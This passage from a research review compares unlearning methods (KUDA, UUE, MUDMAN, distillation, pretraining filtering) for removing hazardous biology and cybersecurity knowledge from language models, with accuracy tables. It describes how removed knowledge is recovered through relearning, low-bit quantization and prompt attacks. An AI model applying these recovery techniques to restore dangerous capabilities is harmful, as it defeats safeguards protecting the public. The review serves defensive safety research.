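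For the prompt test, Fang and colleagues used an attack that checks whether unlearning has only disturbed the model's attention to the important words in a question. A separate language model judged the answers. Under the attack, RMU's accuracy rose sharply and exceeded that of a model that had never seen the texts, while KUDA's stayed below that model's. This is good evidence that KUDA resists the attack better than RMU, but weaker evidence that it removed the knowledge. KUDA's ordinary answers about the news already overlapped with the truth far less than ignorance would explain, and a model that responds incoherently to a subject will also fail questions that emphasise the right words.

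Only the low-precision check covered hazardous knowledge. Developers often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, which rounds it to the nearest value on a coarser grid. If an edit changes a weight by $d$ and the grid spacing is $s>|d|$, rounding gives the same value as before with probability

$$1-\frac{|d|}{s},$$

assuming the original weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid points. A change of one tenth of the spacing vanishes in 90% of weights. Earlier work that Fang and colleagues cite found that rounding can restore knowledge for this reason. They compressed their edited models without further training and obtained these accuracies, in percent:

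| Model | Measure | Original | KUDA, 16-bit | KUDA, 8-bit | KUDA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Biology | 63.8 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.3 |
| | Cybersecurity | 43.8 | 26.8 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| | MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 59.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| | Cybersecurity | 41.8 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| | MMLU | 63.3 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Biology | 74.2 | 28.4 | 27.6 | 26.7 |
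| | Cybersecurity | 45.1 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 25.0 |
| | MMLU | 73.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 |

The largest recovery was on Qwen3's cybersecurity questions at 8 bits, where accuracy rose by 0.7 points. This is about 4% of the drop caused by the edit, and well within what chance could produce. At 4 bits the hazardous scores mostly fell, but MMLU fell too, by almost eight points on Llama 3.1, and general damage of this size could hide a small recovery. The original model's scores at 4 bits would help separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include them.

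The results on MUSE were less consistent. At 4 bits, KUDA's leakage score on the novels rose from 16.6 to 28.7, about half the original model's score, while its answers about the novels got worse. Fang and colleagues treat the rise as a fluctuation because the other measures did not rise with it. That is reasonable, but the test is worth repeating because they are interpreting a single number.

An edit that survives compression is large enough that rounding doesn't undo it. Null-space constrained edits may survive whether or not they remove the knowledge, because an update restricted to a few free directions has to be larger to achieve the same effect.

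Fang and colleagues tested KUDA against compression, but their paper and its appendices contain no relearning test and no probe of the edited model's activations. The omission is surprising because they themselves note that further training can restore supposedly removed information, even without using the forget set, and that such results suggest existing methods obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

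Apart from comparing UUE with a retrained model on TOFU, Wang and colleagues check for leftover memory only with membership inference on Phi-1.5B after removing two authors. A higher score means that the forgotten texts look more like unseen ones. The score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.61 after RMU, 0.62 after UUE-L and 0.64 after UUE. Without a score for the retrained model, the target value is unclear. They rightly treat the result as supplementary, noting that such attacks are sensitive to how researchers choose the texts.

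### What relearning tests have found

In a simple relearning test, the retraining texts may teach the model the answers it is then tested on. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that did not overlap with them. If accuracy on the second group returns, the weights must have held those facts, because the retraining texts can't have supplied them.

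Deeb and Roger's test recovered 88% of the models' original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. They tested fine-tuning-based unlearning methods from 2024, so the figure doesn't estimate how much could be recovered after KUDA or UUE. It does show that a model can score low after unlearning and still retain much of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger also found that tests on facts added by later fine-tuning can overestimate robustness. Results on TOFU and MUSE may therefore be too optimistic, because their models learn the forget set this way. These two benchmarks supply most of the evidence on whether null-space edits leave traces.

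#### MUDMAN and the choice of matrix

Sondej and colleagues designed MUDMAN using resistance to relearning as the measure of success. In hundreds of small experiments, they tried methods from direct edits to attempts to block the updates during retraining. Almost all of the methods raised the loss on the forget set, but retraining typically brought it back down immediately.

MUDMAN protects general ability with a rule for single weights. Let $g_u$ be the unlearning gradient for a weight and $g_r$ the gradient of the retain loss. MUDMAN changes the weight only when the two have the same sign, so the gradient $g$ that it applies is

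$$g=g_u\ \text{ when } g_ug_r>0,\qquad g=0\ \text{ when } g_ug_r\le 0.$$

A small step against $g$ changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\sum_i g_ig_{r,i}$. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so to first order the retain loss cannot rise. With gradients $g_u=(3,-2)$ and $g_r=(1,1)$, MUDMAN keeps $(3,0)$. A null-space projector has the same purpose, but it keeps the layer's outputs nearly fixed on retained text, while the mask lets them change in any way that does not increase the loss. MUDMAN compares signs with a running average of retain gradients because a single batch would be a poor guide to general ability.

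MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model on the forget set and takes the unlearning gradient from that copy. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant circuits dormant, so gradients no longer reach them. In the copy these circuits become active again, so training can continue to erase them. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning gradient to a constant length, because it would otherwise shrink late in training and slow the unlearning.

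They found that the best matrices to edit were the first matrices of the MLP blocks, or the gating matrices in newer models. Editing the output matrix $W$, as the null-space methods KUDA and AlphaEdit do, tended to disrupt general performance a lot without contributing much to unlearning. They argue that this is because only the earlier matrices can switch a neuron off, and a neuron that is off receives no gradient when someone retrains the model.

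The algebra suggests that an edit restricted to $W$ is among the easier ones to reverse by retraining. During retraining, a token with activation $k$ contributes a gradient of the form $gk^\top$ to $W$, so column $i$ receives a gradient proportional to $k_i$. An edit to $W$ does not change the $k$ that enters it at the first edited layer, so the same neurons fire on hazardous text as before, and retraining can correct every column they use. If an edit to the first matrix instead sets $k_i$ to zero, column $i$ receives no gradient. This protection is only partial in newer models, because their smooth activation functions rarely give an exact zero. Still, SSPU edits the matrices that compute $k$, which may give it an advantage that its own tests did not measure.

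For hazardous biology, Sondej and colleagues applied unlearning to a collection of molecular biology texts and allowed the MMLU score to fall by at most one point. After a fixed amount of retraining, a model with no unlearning scored 43.5% on WMDP's biology questions, and MUDMAN scored lowest of the methods compared. Across their experiments, they report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. Removing the mask weakened MUDMAN more than any other change, and the mask accounted for most of its lead over TAR. This is the best evidence that limiting an edit to harmless changes can make it harder to reverse as well as less damaging.

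There are several reasons for caution. The largest model had about a billion weights. Sondej and colleagues searched for the settings that gave each method the best results after retraining, so the scores may partly reflect tuning to that particular attack. The MMLU limit left out questions on biology and health, where unlearning molecular biology would do the most damage. They also simplified TAR by dropping its first stage, and the full method might have done better. They acknowledge that only a test like Deeb and Roger's, with separate facts for retraining and testing, could show whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

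*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (2025), a follow-up by two of the MUDMAN researchers, comes closer to a null-space projection. It finds the main directions in a module's activations and in the gradients at the module's output, then removes them from both before computing the unlearning update. The update therefore avoids directions that carry general content and acts on what is specific to the unwanted facts. CrispEdit uses the same two kinds of statistics to protect a model's predictions.

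On Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports that accuracy after retraining fell at least 30 times as much as with the best competing method. The absolute scores matter more than this ratio, which can be large just because the competitor achieved almost nothing. The result still supports optimism about subspace methods. If unlearning fails to last because it disrupts general features that any retraining soon restores, then protecting those features should make the removal of specific facts more durable. Nobody has tested whether KUDA's projector has this effect.

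### Models that never held the knowledge

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) explains why matching an ignorant model's answers is not enough to show that knowledge is gone. The paper trained a knowledgeable model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information, which is the ideal that TOFU's forget-quality test measures. A few steps of further training restored the ability, because the model had learned to behave as if it were ignorant while its weights kept the capability.

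When they instead trained a randomly initialised model on the unlearned model's outputs, the student learned the behaviour without the hidden capability, because it had never held the knowledge and the teacher's outputs did not contain it. A variant that needs less compute starts the student from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting of this variant resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute.

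A model with a null-space constrained edit could serve as the teacher for this distillation procedure. The edit would have to avoid causing incoherent answers or lost abilities, because the student would copy those too. Adding distillation would also remove the main practical advantage of these edits, their speed. The edits take minutes, while the time needed for distillation is closer to that of training the model again.

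Fang and colleagues say that WMDP has no retrained model to serve as a reference because hazardous knowledge is spread so widely through training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides such a reference for biological threats. The researchers filtered texts related to these threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training can withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt.

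These models would allow the strongest test in the ranking. A researcher could apply KUDA to a model trained on the unfiltered data, then briefly retrain the edited, unedited and filtered models in the same way. Retraining on one set of facts and scoring on another would exclude answers learned during retraining. The researcher could also run the edit with and without its projector to see whether protecting the retained directions makes the knowledge easier to recover, as the argument from construction suggests, or harder, as the results with MUDMAN's mask suggest.
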